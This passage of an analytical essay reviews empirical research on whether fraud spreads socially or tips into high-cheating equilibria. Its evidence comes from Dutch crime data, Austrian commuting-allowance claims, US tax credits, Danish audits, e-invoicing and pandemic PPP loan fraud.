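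Even taken at face value, these results are evidence of a multiplier, not a tipping point. In the chain, turning one committed law-abider into a committed thief also turns the copiers who follow, and their average number depends only on π. That number is the same whether 2 percent or 20 percent of the city steals, so there is no critical level. Glaeser and colleagues chose this design deliberately. If people responded to the average behaviour of the whole city, as in the worked model with a large k, cities should cluster around a few distinct crime rates. They did not, and a great deal of variance remained even after allowing for up to seven clusters. Multiple equilibria could still exist in some places, but they don't explain the pattern by themselves.

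### Offenders in Dutch neighbourhoods

Two decades later, Bernasco, de Graaff and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with data on individuals in *Social Interactions and Crime Revisited*. They combined police records with population data for about 14.3 million people aged 10 to 89 in some 4,000 Dutch neighbourhoods, averaging about 4,000 residents each. About 1.5 percent of these people became crime suspects in 2006. They estimated the equation from the worked model, where *x* is the share of offenders in the neighbourhood and *a* includes age, sex, ethnic origin and neighbourhood characteristics.

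Bernasco and colleagues first estimated how likely each person was to offend given age, sex and origin, and obtained a separate score for each neighbourhood. They then asked whether a higher share of offenders raised that score. Simply comparing the two would be misleading, because anything unmeasured that encourages crime in a neighbourhood, such as a badly lit shopping street, raises both. They therefore predicted the share of offenders each neighbourhood would have without unmeasured influences, and used only the differences in that predicted share.

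After the correction, the estimated influence for all crimes and all ages fell from 0.603 to 0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. For people aged 12 to 18, it fell from 0.392 to 0.056. When the researchers described residents' surroundings by municipality instead of by neighbourhood, to reduce distortion from families choosing where to live, the estimates for the young were larger, between 0.21 and 0.34, and clearly significant. Influence was strongest for property crime. Bernasco and colleagues concluded that the influence is real but does not create large multipliers or multiple equilibria that matter in practice. They suggested that earlier studies had overestimated it because they lacked detailed individual data.

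Their case against tipping is based on the offender rates neighbourhoods actually had. For property crime by young people, the equation does have a second stable equilibrium, with about 92 percent offending, but no neighbourhood was near it. A few neighbourhoods had reached the level from which crime would climb towards it in the version with municipal characteristics, but none had in the version with neighbourhood characteristics. At most four neighbourhoods in the Netherlands had offender rates above 10 percent for any type of crime. The 92 percent is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and it results from the shape of the logistic curve as much as from the behaviour of Dutch teenagers.

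The small multiplier deserves less weight. Bernasco and colleagues calculated values between 1.018 and 1.031 for neighbourhoods where 10 percent offend, but the calculation appears to mix two scales. Their curves measure the offender rate in percent, so a coefficient of 0.10 is equivalent to a k of 10 in the worked model, where x is a share. Without that conversion, their coefficients would all be well below 4, and the second equilibrium they find would be impossible. Yet the multiplier calculation appears to combine the same coefficients with the rate as a share. On a consistent scale, a coefficient of 0.21 would give a multiplier of about 1.5 in a neighbourhood where 1.5 percent offend, before allowing for the weaker influence they found in densely built areas. That is still modest, but it doesn't rule out a tipping point at a higher level of crime. In the worked model, an office with k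 = 6 has a multiplier of only 1.1 when 2 percent forge.

The study is also only indirect evidence about forged documents. Its records cover suspects, and the police solve only about a fifth of recorded crimes. The records also omit cases from the special investigative services, so tax crimes and social security fraud are underrepresented. Someone who fakes a receipt may get the idea from a colleague or an online group, and neighbors may have no influence. The Dutch data do show that much apparent influence can disappear once researchers account for who lives where and what else their surroundings have in common.

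### Signs of tipping in data

Both studies suggest that it is easier to find evidence that cheaters influence others than evidence of a sudden jump in cheating. If forgery had passed a tipping point, an institution's data should show some of the following signs, provided the data measure how common forgery is and not only how much is detected.

- Cheating rises far more than the fall in forging cost would explain. A rising share isn't enough, because even with k = 0 the percentage of forgers grows faster and faster as costs fall. In that case, however, each equal cut in cost multiplies the odds of forging by the same factor. With strong influence, the factor itself grows. At k = 6, cutting the average forging cost from $68 to $63 multiplies the odds by 1.8, and cutting it from $63 to $58 multiplies them by 2.0, against 1.65 both times without influence.
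- Similar offices end up at very different levels, with few in between. An insurer's branches might have 3 or 90 percent forged photographs under the same rules and for the same kind of customer, and hardly any branch might have 40 percent. A smooth spread of rates would point to ordinary differences or to local copying of the kind that Glaeser and colleagues modelled.
- Cheating stays high after the institution restores the old costs or penalties. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that many claimants happened to be close to the margin, since those people would turn honest again. It requires the institution to restore the same deterrent, because a stricter one could bring fraud down even past a tipping point.
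- People start to cheat after contact with cheats, and those without such contact do not, although both groups have the same tools. A fall in forging cost that works on everybody separately should raise cheating in both groups at about the same time.
- The number of cases that investigators uncover stays flat while the share of forgeries in random checks rises. This would indicate congestion. An office that can handle 300 cases will report about 300 whether there are 1,000 forgeries or 5,000.

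Several ordinary events can also produce these signs. Existing forgers may switch to AI tools, which increases the number of AI-made fakes without increasing forgery overall. One gang may file hundreds of claims, making it look as if many people are copying each other. An institution may also buy a new detector and find fraud that was already there. Random checks using the same method before and after the change would avoid the detector problem, and counting claimants instead of claims would avoid the gang problem, unless the gang used many names.

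## Tax returns in Austria and Denmark

Few institutions have good enough data to look for these signs. Tax authorities come closest, because they see the same people year after year, know where most of them work and sometimes audit a random sample. An entry on a tax return is also a claim that benefits the taxpayer if the tax office believes it. Austrian records show how false claims spread from one workplace to another, and Danish audits show that little cheating remains when an employer or a bank reports the same figure.

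### Commuting distances in Austria

Austrian employees who live far from work can deduct a commuter allowance from their taxable income, which rises in steps with distance. In 2012, an employee without usable public transport could deduct €372 a year for a commute of 2 to 20 km, €1,476 for 20 to 40 km, €2,568 for 40 to 60 km and €3,672 beyond that. Someone who lived 39 km away and claimed the 40 to 60 km band gained an extra €1,092 in deductions.

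Employees told their employer which band applied, and the payroll office adjusted their tax. The law required employers to check, but most didn't. They gained nothing by checking, employees usually paid any fine, and online route planners were still rare. Tax inspectors seldom looked at these claims when they audited a firm. Employees could cheat without forging a document, so the burden of making a false claim was little more than moral discomfort.

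Paetzold and Winner (2016), in *Taking the high road?*, identified the false claims without an audit. They linked the tax records of Austrian private-sector employees from 1995 to 2005 with social security records of each person's employer. They calculated the shortest drive between the centres of the employee's and the employer's postcode areas, and compared the band for that distance with the band the employee had claimed. They left out people on the lower rates for users of public transport, whose route is often longer than the drive, which left about 500,000 people and 1.9 million yearly claims.

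Although distances between postcodes are imprecise, the resulting errors should fall about equally on both sides of a threshold, and the false claims did not. Among commuters who lived 38 to 40 km from work, 57 percent claimed too high a band and 12 percent too low a one, and the share of wrong claims dropped abruptly just past 40 km, a pattern that carelessness would not produce. A large retailer also gave Paetzold and Winner the exact addresses of 3,575 commuting employees, and the drops at the thresholds were even sharper in that data.

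Paetzold and Winner conclude that employees overstated about 30 percent of all claims. That matches the average for the three upper bands, where 26, 44 and 35 percent of claims were too high. They could not measure overstatement in the lowest band, because a 2 km commute often lies within one postcode area. If those claims are included in the total, the share they could show to be too high is about 14 percent. By either measure, many employees who could have cheated with almost no risk did not, including more than a third of those living just short of a threshold. Some may not have known how easy cheating was.

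### People who changed jobs

Employees were more likely to overstate their commute if their colleagues did. When the share of cheating colleagues was 10 percentage points higher, an employee was 3.5 points more likely to cheat, after allowing for income, distance, industry and region. Colleagues may influence each other, or they may only have something in common that the data don't record.

To separate the two, Paetzold and Winner followed about 18,700 people who changed employers but kept their home and worked in the same postcode area, so their measured commute and the allowance they were entitled to stayed the same. The newcomers could not have influenced their new colleagues before arriving. They also had to make a new claim with the new employer, whereas an employee who asks the same employer for a higher band without having moved house invites suspicion.

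People who moved to a firm with more cheating began to cheat more. Their probability of cheating rose by about 1 percentage point for every 10-point increase in the share of cheats between their old firm and their new one. Those who moved to a firm with less cheating hardly changed. Their probability of cheating fell by about 0.2 points for every 10-point decrease, a change indistinguishable from zero.

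A simpler comparison gives weaker evidence of asymmetry. Paetzold and Winner divided firms into three equal groups by their share of cheats and followed people who started in the middle group. Relative to those who stayed in that group, cheating rose by 6 points among people who moved to the highest group and fell by 0.6 points among people who moved to the lowest. Both estimates have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the rise is only marginally significant and the true fall could be sizeable. The case for asymmetry rests on the first analysis, which uses all the job changers and rejects equal effects in the two directions.

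The asymmetry counts against the explanation that some firms check claims and others don't, because people who joined strict firms would then have had to become honest, and they did not. However, the influence need not have come from other cheats. Paetzold and Winner include personnel staff among the colleagues, and a payroll clerk could teach a whole firm to overstate claims through the questions they ask newcomers. The clerk's advice is the same however many employees have followed it, so cheating that spreads this way doesn't cause more cheating.

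Even if all the influence came from cheating colleagues, it would be far too weak to cause a jump. In the worked model, the effect of other people's cheating on one person's probability of cheating is kx(1 − x). With 30 percent of colleagues cheating (x = 0.3), an effect of 0.1 implies a k of about 0.5, and a jump requires a k above 4. Even the effect of 0.35 estimated for all employees, which may partly reflect unrecorded things that colleagues share, implies a k of only 1.7. Errors in the postcode distances probably make the measured influence too small, but the conclusion would change only if most of the influence went unmeasured.

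### Know-how, norms and hysteresis

A newcomer might learn from colleagues that nobody checks the distance, or might come to feel that rounding it up is normal. Either would explain why people go on cheating after they leave, because they would still know that false claims get through, or might still feel no guilt about making them.

Paetzold and Winner tried to tell the two explanations apart by looking at two other payslip entries, the tax credits for single parents and single earners, which employers also could not check. If colleagues had weakened newcomers' scruples about tax in general, claims for these credits should also have risen among people who moved to firms with more cheating on commutes, but they did not. Paetzold and Winner therefore favour the explanation based on information, although they call the result inconclusive.

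I would give the test little weight. An employee can report a 38 km commute as 41 km without involving anyone else, but a false claim to be a single parent requires a dependant's social security number and a lie about the family. Many people would do the first and never consider the second. The results therefore fit a norm that excuses only exaggerated commuting distances as well as they fit the spread of information. Closing the loophole could help distinguish the two explanations, because people who had only learned about it would stop, while people whose scruples had weakened might look for another.

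On either explanation, people can keep cheating after the cause is gone. If 100 employees move from a firm where 10 percent overstate their commute to one where 40 percent do, the estimates above imply that about three of them start cheating. If they later move to another firm where 10 percent cheat, at most one stops, so more of them cheat than before the first move.

This is hysteresis, but it differs from the kind in the worked model, where a temporary campaign can end the cheating because each cheat depends on the others. If individuals keep the habit, a campaign that reduces cheating in an office protects future recruits but does little to reform those who have already learned to cheat. Cheating then falls mainly as people leave. If 5 percent of the staff retire each year and honest newcomers replace them, about half of the extra cheating remains after 13 years. Cheating that persists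 after an institution makes it as hard as it was before is therefore weaker evidence of a tipping point than it first appears, because individual habit alone can produce it.

### The official distance calculator

Since 2014, Austrian employees have no longer estimated their commuting distance themselves. They enter their details in an official online calculator, the *Pendlerrechner*, and give the printout to their employer. The rules, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 5 PV Inkrafttreten*, apply to pay periods ending after 31 December 2013. The calculator removed most of the opportunity to cheat without addressing employees' willingness to do so, so it could have shown how quickly cheating ends once the opportunity is gone.

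It remains unclear whether the calculator reduced false claims. In a short account of their study, Paetzold and Winner wrote that it was too early to assess the new software, and no later published estimate appears to exist. The total number of claims would not show the calculator's effect, because the allowance had also changed. A year after the reform, the Austrian politician Werner Herbert noted in a parliamentary question, *Evaluierung der Zumutbarkeitsbestimmungen bei der Pendlerpauschale*, that part-time workers had first become able to claim in 2013. That change would have added claims shortly before the calculator began to remove them. According to JUSLINE, when a new printout gave a smaller allowance than one the employee had already handed in, the cut applied only from 2015.

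Claims also changed a great deal without any calculator. Figures published by the Austrian Parliament show that about 93,000 people lost the allowance in 2012, about 72,000 of them without moving, and that about 57,000 gained it without moving. Herbert reported widespread anger about the calculator, but both cheats and honest commuters who received too little would have been angry. A proper test would repeat the original comparison with data from after 2014. If the calculator worked, the abrupt drops in false claims at 20, 40 and 60 km should have disappeared.

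### A tax credit in American neighbourhoods

Paetzold and Winner took their design from *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods...*, a 2013 study of the earned income tax credit by Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Emmanuel Saez. The credit, an American payment to people with low earnings, rises with earnings up to a maximum, stays level over a range of earnings and then falls. A self-employed parent who has earned too little for the maximum can therefore gain by reporting more income than they earned. Wage earners can't easily do this, because their employers report their true earnings to the tax authority.

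Chetty, Friedman and Saez measured how many claimants in each area were self-employed and reported almost exactly the earnings at which the credit first reaches its maximum. There was a spike at that level among the self-employed but not among wage earners, and audit data indicated that most of it came from false reports. In the mid-1990s the spike was concentrated in a few parts of the country. Over the following decade or so it spread to many others, and it tended to be larger where many claimants lived close together.

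People who moved to an area with more of this reporting began to receive larger credits, but the credits of people who moved to an area with less of it did not fall. This is the same asymmetry as in Austria, but among neighbours instead of colleagues, and Chetty, Friedman and Saez also explain it by learning and memory. Neighbours may have learned some of what they knew from the same paid tax preparers and not from each other.

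The slow spread fits learning better than a jump between two equilibria. Areas differed by degree, and the practice took years to spread even though every self-employed parent had the same form and incentive. Many of them reported honestly because they did not know about the practice. This protection does not depend on how hard a document is to forge, and an institution can lose it without noticing.

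### The Danish audits

In Denmark, the tax authority agreed to an experiment that measured directly how common noncompliance was. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) began with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter warning that it might audit their next return.

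Danish employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority what they have paid each person, and the authority fills in most of the return before the taxpayer sees it. These reports cover about 95 percent of income. Kleven and colleagues found that people evaded tax on about 0.3 percent of this income and around 40 percent of the income they reported themselves. Because self-reported income is a small part of the total, the overall evasion rate was only about 2 percent.

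Both the audits and the letters increased the income people reported themselves in the following year. Neither affected the income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Personal characteristics such as age and sex explained much less of the evasion than opportunity did. Most Danes were unable to cheat on most of their income, but their evasion on the rest suggests that many were willing.

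The 40 percent figure is probably too low, because auditors can miss cash that leaves no trace. The comparison between the two kinds of income is also limited, because people who live mostly on self-reported income, such as small business owners, may differ from employees in ways that affect their honesty.

### Dependants and income in the United States

A change in American tax rules avoids that last difficulty because it changed how the same taxpayers reported one item. Before tax year 1987, a parent claiming an exemption for a child had only to write down a name. From that year, the return also had to give a Social Security number for every dependant aged five or over. About seven million dependants, nearly one in ten of those claimed the year before, disappeared from American returns, even though the exemption had just risen from $1,080 to $1,900 per person.

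Some of the missing dependants were real. A parent may not have obtained a number in time, and some divorced parents had both been claiming the same child, perhaps in good faith. But many were invented or belonged on somebody else's return. Sara LaLumia and James Sallee, in *The Value of Honesty* (2013), point out that far fewer people invented dependants than passed up the chance to. Because the gain was large and the risk small, they infer that many taxpayers value honesty highly. Some Austrian commuters who lived just short of a threshold claimed correctly, which suggests the same.

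The fall in 1987 was also quick, whereas we would expect a slow decline if cheating stopped only as people forgot how to do it. People who had invented a child the year before still knew how, but a name was no longer enough to claim one. This supports the view that removing an opportunity to cheat can end the habit at once, without any change in what people know or feel.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, estimates in its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) that taxpayers misreport 1 percent of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They misreport 6 percent of income such as pensions, interest and dividends, which payers report, mostly without withholding tax. They misreport 55 percent of income that is subject to little or no reporting, such as income from rents, farms and people's own businesses. This last group accounts for $179 billion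 of the $381 billion in tax that individuals were projected to leave off returns filed on time, while wages account for $9 billion.

These rates include honest mistakes as well as fraud. Unlike the Danish rates, they also include an allowance for evasion that auditors missed, so the difference between 55 and 40 percent is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. *Tax Fraud* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, estimates the loss from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. That is about 2 to 6 percent of the tax owed, whereas people and firms fail to pay about 15 percent on time.

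The American figures cannot yet show any effect of generative AI, because the compliance rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016 and the IRS assumes that behaviour has not changed since. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025. In September 2026, GAO still used 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of the tax owed.

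### Why reports from payers work

In the $40 dinner example, a liar gives up when c + pF is greater than (1 − p)G. If an employer has already told the tax office what it paid, a computer can find the mismatch when an employee declares less, and a forged payslip does not help because the office does not read payslips. So p is close to 1, (1 − p)G is close to zero, and the employee declares the true amount even if forging costs nothing.

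Computer matching also reduces enforcement congestion. A program compares every return with the reports, so the chance of detecting a mismatch does not fall as more people cheat. Staff still have to follow up the mismatches, so a backlog can build up, but the office knows which returns are involved.

The payer's report has to be true, and payers mostly have reasons to make it so. Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez explain why in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016). A firm of any size needs accurate wage records to run its business, and it deducts wages from its taxable profit, so understating them raises its own tax. Where the employer and the employees would both save tax by agreeing on false figures, they all have to keep the secret. If each employee has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it survives the year is 95 percent in a firm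 of five, 37 percent in a firm of 100 and less than 1 percent in a firm of 500.

The Austrian allowance lacked these conditions. Employers had no business reason to know how far their staff drove, and they had nothing to lose if the figure was wrong. They were legally third parties, but in practice they passed on what the employee told them. An institution gains little from third-party confirmation if the third party only repeats what the claimant said.

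### Where reports from payers fail

Collusion is easiest in small firms, where an owner can pay part of a wage in cash and both sides save tax. Cash sales to households are even harder to trace, because the customer has no reason to report them. The Brazilian state of São Paulo gave customers a reason by rewarding those who asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it, and it let them check online whether the shop had declared the sale. Joana Naritomi found in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019) that shops' reported sales rose by at least 21 percent over four years.

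Firms can also move their cheating to an entry that nobody else reports. *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, documents this in Ecuador. The tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with other sources, such as customers' records, and wrote to firms that seemed to have declared too little. Firms that amended their returns declared more revenue, matching the authority's figure when the letter stated it. But they also declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

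Suppose a firm had declared sales of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, but the tax authority knew its sales were $130,000. The firm now declares the missing $30,000 in sales and another $28,800 in costs. Its taxable profit rises from $10,000 to $11,200, so at a tax rate of 25 percent it pays an extra $300 instead of $7,500.

Some of the new costs may have been real, since a firm that hides sales may also hide some of the purchases behind them. But real costs are unlikely to have followed the authority's letters so closely. This is a warning for institutions worried about forged documents, because information on one part of a claim can shift cheating to the parts that still depend on submitted evidence. Welfare offices that check incomes against payroll and bank data face a similar problem with rent and household size.

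### Electronic invoices

Governments have responded by making invoices a source of third-party information. Under the strictest form of electronic invoicing, the seller sends each invoice as structured data through a government platform, which records it and passes it to the buyer. The tax office can then compare the seller's declared sales with the buyer's declared purchases. An invoice that exists only as a picture or a PDF no longer counts as evidence, however convincing it looks.

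Value added tax, which most countries charge on sales, already gives business buyers and sellers opposing interests. The buyer can reclaim the tax shown on its invoices, so it wants the seller to record the full price, while the seller would like to record less. Electronic invoicing lets the tax office see where their records differ without asking either of them for paper.

Several Latin American countries adopted such systems early, and Italy has required them for most domestic sales since 2019. Poland made its national platform compulsory for the largest firms in February 2026 and for most others in April. Belgium has required businesses to send each other electronic invoices since January 2026, but the invoices travel over a private network and the tax authority does not yet receive copies. French law requires every business to be able to receive electronic invoices from September 2026.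 Larger firms must also issue them from that date, and small firms a year later. Germany has required businesses to accept electronic invoices since 2025 and is phasing in a requirement to send them. The European Union will extend digital reporting to trade between its member states in July 2030.

The Polish and Italian approach is much more useful for detecting forgery than the Belgian one in its present form. A common format makes invoices easier to process, but a tax office without its own copy still relies on what the claimant supplies.

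The evidence on electronic invoicing is encouraging but modest. In *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance* (2022), Matthieu Bellon, Era Dabla-Norris and colleagues studied Peru, which made electronic invoices compulsory for different groups of firms at different times. Reported sales, purchases and value added rose by more than 5 percent in the first year, with the effect concentrated among small firms and in sectors where evasion had been more common.

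A platform can establish who issued an invoice and what it contains, but not whether anyone delivered the goods. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Paul Carrillo, Dave Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade in false invoices in Ecuador, where "ghost firms" that do no real business issue receipts so that their clients can deduct invented costs. About 5 percent of Ecuadorian firms used these receipts in a given year, and the receipts made up 14 percent of those firms' purchases. The seller and the buyer share an interest in the deception, so their false records match. The tax office recovered substantial sums when it pursued the clients, who had assets, instead of the ghost firms.

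Such fraud needs an accomplice with a registered business, which costs more than an image generator and creates records linking the seller to every client, so it would not be worthwhile for a $40 dinner claim. But most of the European mandates cover trade between businesses, and an employee who pays the restaurant as a private customer usually still gets an ordinary receipt.

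## Pandemic loans in the United States

Tax offices can check much of what people claim against reports from employers and banks. In April 2020 the United States began lending hundreds of billions of dollars to small firms with almost no such checks, so that the money would arrive before they laid off staff. The programme closed in mid-2021, before generative AI could help many people forge an application, but false claims were already very easy to make because lenders asked for so little proof.

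### The Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) made about 11.5 million loans worth $793 billion. In the first phase, from April to August 2020, a firm with up to 500 employees could borrow two and a half times its average monthly payroll, up to $10 million. Salaries counted only up to $100,000 a year, so a self-employed person could borrow at most about $20,800. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that ran the programme, forgave the loan if the firm spent it on wages, rent and certain other costs, which in effect made it a grant.

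Banks and other private lenders handled the applications. *Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) explains that these lenders had little reason to check them closely. The SBA guaranteed the loans in full, and the law protected lenders from penalties if the borrower had signed the required statements. Lenders also earned a fee of 5 percent on loans up to $350,000. From February 2021, the fee on a loan of $50,000 or less was $2,500 or half the loan, whichever was smaller. A lender that approved $20,000 for an invented business therefore earned $1,000 in 2020 and $2,500 in the spring of 2021, and the government bore the loss.

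Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* puts total fees at $38 billion and describes lenders uploading pictures of Barbie and Ken dolls as identity photographs for fake businesses. The SBA could audit any loan afterwards but guaranteed an audit only for loans above $2 million.

### How much of the money went to fraud

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, searched the public loan records for signs of false applications. They flagged a loan if the borrower was a company without a valid state registration, if several loans went to the same home address, or if pay per employee was at least three times the local average for the industry. They also flagged firms that had reported a very different number of employees to another relief programme, the Economic Injury Disaster Loans (EIDL). EIDL offered a grant of $1,000 per employee for up to ten employees,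 so some one-person firms claimed to employ ten.

About 12 percent of PPP loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one flag. An honest firm can be flagged because it let its registration lapse, and the tests don't flag a registered firm that adds two invented employees to its payroll. But Griffin and colleagues applied the same tests to every loan, so a rise in flags, unlike a rise in detected fraud, can't come from lenders looking harder. A broader method, which counts loans beyond the number of businesses the census recorded in each county and industry, gave $117 billion.

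The SBA's inspector general published official estimates for two large programmes in June 2023, and the Government Accountability Office produced one for a third.

| Programme | Paid out | Estimated fraud | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | $793 billion | $64 billion | 8% |
| EIDL | over $400 billion | $136 billion | 33% |
| Unemployment insurance | $872 billion | $100–135 billion | 11–15% |

The two SBA figures for "potentially fraudulent" loans are based on indicators such as shared internet addresses and duplicate employer numbers, not on random checks that would estimate how common fraud was. Arizent's *An avalanche of fraud buried a small-business relief program* reports that when the inspector general raised an early alarm in 2020, the SBA replied that many of the loans in question were legitimate.

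The chance of punishment was tiny. Reason (2024) reported that by April 2024 the Justice Department had charged more than 3,500 people with fraud against all the relief programmes together, or about one person for every 400 flagged PPP loans. If the probability of punishment, p, is 0.25 percent and forging costs nothing, a false claim for $20,000 is worthwhile for anyone who would regard the penalty as a loss of less than $8 million. The risk on small loans was probably even lower, because prosecutors concentrate on large cases. One enforcement drive in the summer of 2026 covered more than 160 defendants who had tried to obtain about $245 million, an average of about $1.5 million each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and SBA OIG* (2026).

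Some borrowers reasoned the same way. Griffin and colleagues quote a Reddit post that described enforcement congestion, arguing that "it's literally impossible to prosecute every single person who took one out". Even so, most people who could have invented a business did not, either because their conscience stopped them or because they didn't know how easy it was. Those who didn't know can learn quickly once their friends start talking about it.

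### Fraud and friendship

The share of loans flagged ranged from almost zero in some counties to more than 30 percent in others. It was 31.7 percent in Cook County, which contains Chicago, and 6.1 percent in Los Angeles County. Within a single county, the rate could range from 5 to 45 percent across zip codes.

To test whether friendships could explain this pattern, Griffin and colleagues used data on Facebook friendships between zip codes. They divided the number of friendships between two zip codes by the product of their numbers of users, so that having many users would not make places seem more closely connected. They then measured each zip code's exposure through friends by averaging the flagged loans per resident in all other zip codes, giving more weight to those with closer ties. For example, if people in A are three times as likely to have a friend in B as in C, and B has four flagged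 loans per 100 residents while C has none, A's exposure is three per 100. They also calculated a second average using physical distance instead of friendship.

Exposure to fraud through friends strongly predicted flagged loans. Among zip codes in the same county with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those with exposure one standard deviation higher had 1.07 standard deviations more flagged loans per resident. Physical closeness to fraud also predicted flagged loans, but not after Griffin and colleagues accounted for friendships.

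To follow the spread over time, they identified the 10 percent of zip codes with the highest flag rates in the programme's first month and ranked the rest by their ties to those places. They then matched each zip code in the third with the strongest ties to one with weak ties and a nearly identical first-month flag rate. By the end of the programme, flagged loans had reached 35 percent of the total in the strongly connected zip codes and less than 20 percent in the others.

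Both groups began below about 7 percent, so flags rose substantially even where ties were weak. If the weakly connected places show what would have happened without influence, the social multiplier is about 2. This estimate is crude because the weakly connected places also had friends elsewhere, which biases it downward, and any unmeasured similarity between connected places biases it upward.

### Similar people

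People tend to befriend others like themselves, so two connected places might have similar fraud rates without influencing each other. Adding controls for income, poverty, race, education, unemployment and population density hardly changed the result. Griffin and colleagues calculated that unmeasured differences would need about six times the influence of the measured ones to fully explain the result, assuming that measured and unmeasured differences together could account for 90 percent of the variation. They also built an index of exposure to demographically similar places, which predicted fraud on its own but not once they included friendships.

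A local advertising campaign or a crooked accountant could raise fraud in several neighbouring zip codes at once, and neighbours are often friends. To separate such local causes from the influence of friends, Griffin and colleagues ran another test. They used each zip code's ties to places more than 500 miles away to predict its total exposure, and related flagged loans only to the predicted part. These distant ties serve as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in exposure that should have nothing to do with local events. The estimates were as large as before, or slightly larger.

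The instrument accounts well for local causes but less well for similarity between people. Relatives in Chicago and Atlanta may be as alike as neighbours, so an online advertisement aimed at people like them can reach both.

The details of the applications are better evidence that fraud spread through social ties. One online-oriented lender, Cross River Bank, made 4,299 loans of exactly $20,000 to supposed insurance agencies in Illinois, almost all with one employee. It also made 938 loans of $20,000 to businesses listed under miscellaneous crop farming, most with eight employees and many in Cook County, which is mostly urban. Counties with stronger friendship ties to Cook County had more Cross River loans that matched these on industry, amount and number of employees. Similar people in different counties might be equally dishonest, but they would be unlikely to make up the same details independently.

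Such recipes spread through social media. Griffin and colleagues found 136 public groups on one large platform that discussed pandemic relief, and matched 17,615 of their 123,263 members to PPP loans by name. They used only names that were unique among borrowers, and at least 86 percent of the 200 matches they checked were correct. Some groups helped people fill in forms. Others advertised secret "sauce" and "methods", and members of groups with such words in their names had much higher flag rates. The comparison shows that the people exchanging instructions often had suspicious loans, but not that membership led anyone to cheat, because people who already meant to cheat may have joined the second kind of group.

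Fraud can also appear to spread from person to person when one dishonest intermediary, like a payroll clerk in Austria, is behind many of the cases and no case makes the next more likely. The EIDL application asked who had helped the borrower, and Griffin and colleagues examined 712 agents who had each helped with at least 25 loans. Of these agents, 10.5 percent had at least 15 percent of their loans flagged as suspicious, compared with the 1.4 percent expected by chance. An agent's earlier record also predicted whether the next loan would be suspicious. Friends often used the same agents, so fraud that came from a shared agent could look as if it had passed between friends.

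### Lax lenders

Most of the growth in suspicious loans came through fintechs, lenders that operated mainly online and competed on speed. In the median county, the share of fintech loans flagged as suspicious rose from 6.9 percent in April 2020 to 28.7 percent in May 2021, while the share at traditional lenders rose from 6.1 to 10 percent. An employee of one fintech told the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that the company processed loans very quickly and with less checking (*Lamborghinis, Strip Clubs, Bogus Companies, and Lies*).

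Lax lenders alone can't explain where suspicious loans were concentrated. Anyone with an internet connection could use them, yet the flag rate on fintech loans in May 2021 ranged from 9 percent to 48 percent across counties, leaving out the most extreme twentieth at each end. Friendship didn't spread fraud through careful lenders, though. Among traditional lenders, Griffin and colleagues found almost no relation between suspicious loans in a zip code and those of its residents' friends.

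The two explanations fit together if friends told each other which lender didn't check. People in zip codes whose friends used Womply or BlueAcorn, the two largest fintech platforms in the programme, tended to use the same one. Friendship had little or no such effect on the use of Bank of America or JPMorgan Chase. In the terms of the dinner example, a lender that didn't check made cheating easier and less likely to be caught.

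Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* blames the federal government for failing to oversee its own programme. That is hard to dispute, because the fees and guarantees were federal policy. It is also consistent with the evidence on friends, because fraud differed between Chicago and Los Angeles under the same rules.

### Tipping or fast diffusion

The fraud may have passed a tipping point, or a way to cheat may have spread quickly among people who would have used it regardless of what others did. Either could produce the rapid rise that Griffin and colleagues found, and in either case cheating would be more common among the friends of people who cheated.

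The evidence fits diffusion better than tipping. The identical applications point to shared instructions, and a multiplier of about 2 doesn't require a jump. In the worked model, a k of about 2.5 produces a multiplier of that size, while tipping requires a k of 4. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the speed is consistent with a cascade in social norms, and some online posts did excuse the fraud by pointing to tax evasion by the rich. But good instructions shared by phone could have spread the fraud just as fast. False claims for the earned income credit spread over more than a decade, perhaps because neighbours passed on the method more slowly than online groups do.

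Other things changed as fraud spread. The higher fees for small loans took effect in February 2021, just as suspicious lending peaked, giving lenders a stronger reason to seek out the kind of loan that cheats preferred. The flag rate, which is a share of loans, could also rise without any more people cheating. By one estimate, 94 percent of eligible firms eventually received a PPP loan, and as fewer honest firms remained to apply for the first time, false claims could make up a larger share of loans to new borrowers. Griffin and colleagues found the same link with friendship when they counted flagged loans per resident, so the shrinking pool of honest applicants can't account for the spread between places, but it may account for some of the rise over time.

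The programme closed after 14 months, so nobody could run the decisive test, which was to restore ordinary checks and see whether fraud stayed high. The closest evidence is what members of relief groups did next. In the quarter of groups with the highest flag rates, 9.6 percent of members had joined groups promoting other suspicious schemes in 2022 and 2023, compared with 1.1 percent in the quarter with the lowest rates. People may have picked up a lasting habit from the programme, or the same people may have been looking for such schemes all along.

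### The document rule of 2021

The programme did tighten one requirement. On 6 January 2021, shortly before the second phase, the SBA announced that firms seeking another loan must have lost at least a quarter of their sales in 2020 compared with 2019. Firms asking for more than $150,000 had to send proof with their application, such as a tax return, bank statements or quarterly accounts. Firms asking for $150,000 or less only had to keep the proof and produce it if the SBA asked or when they applied for forgiveness.

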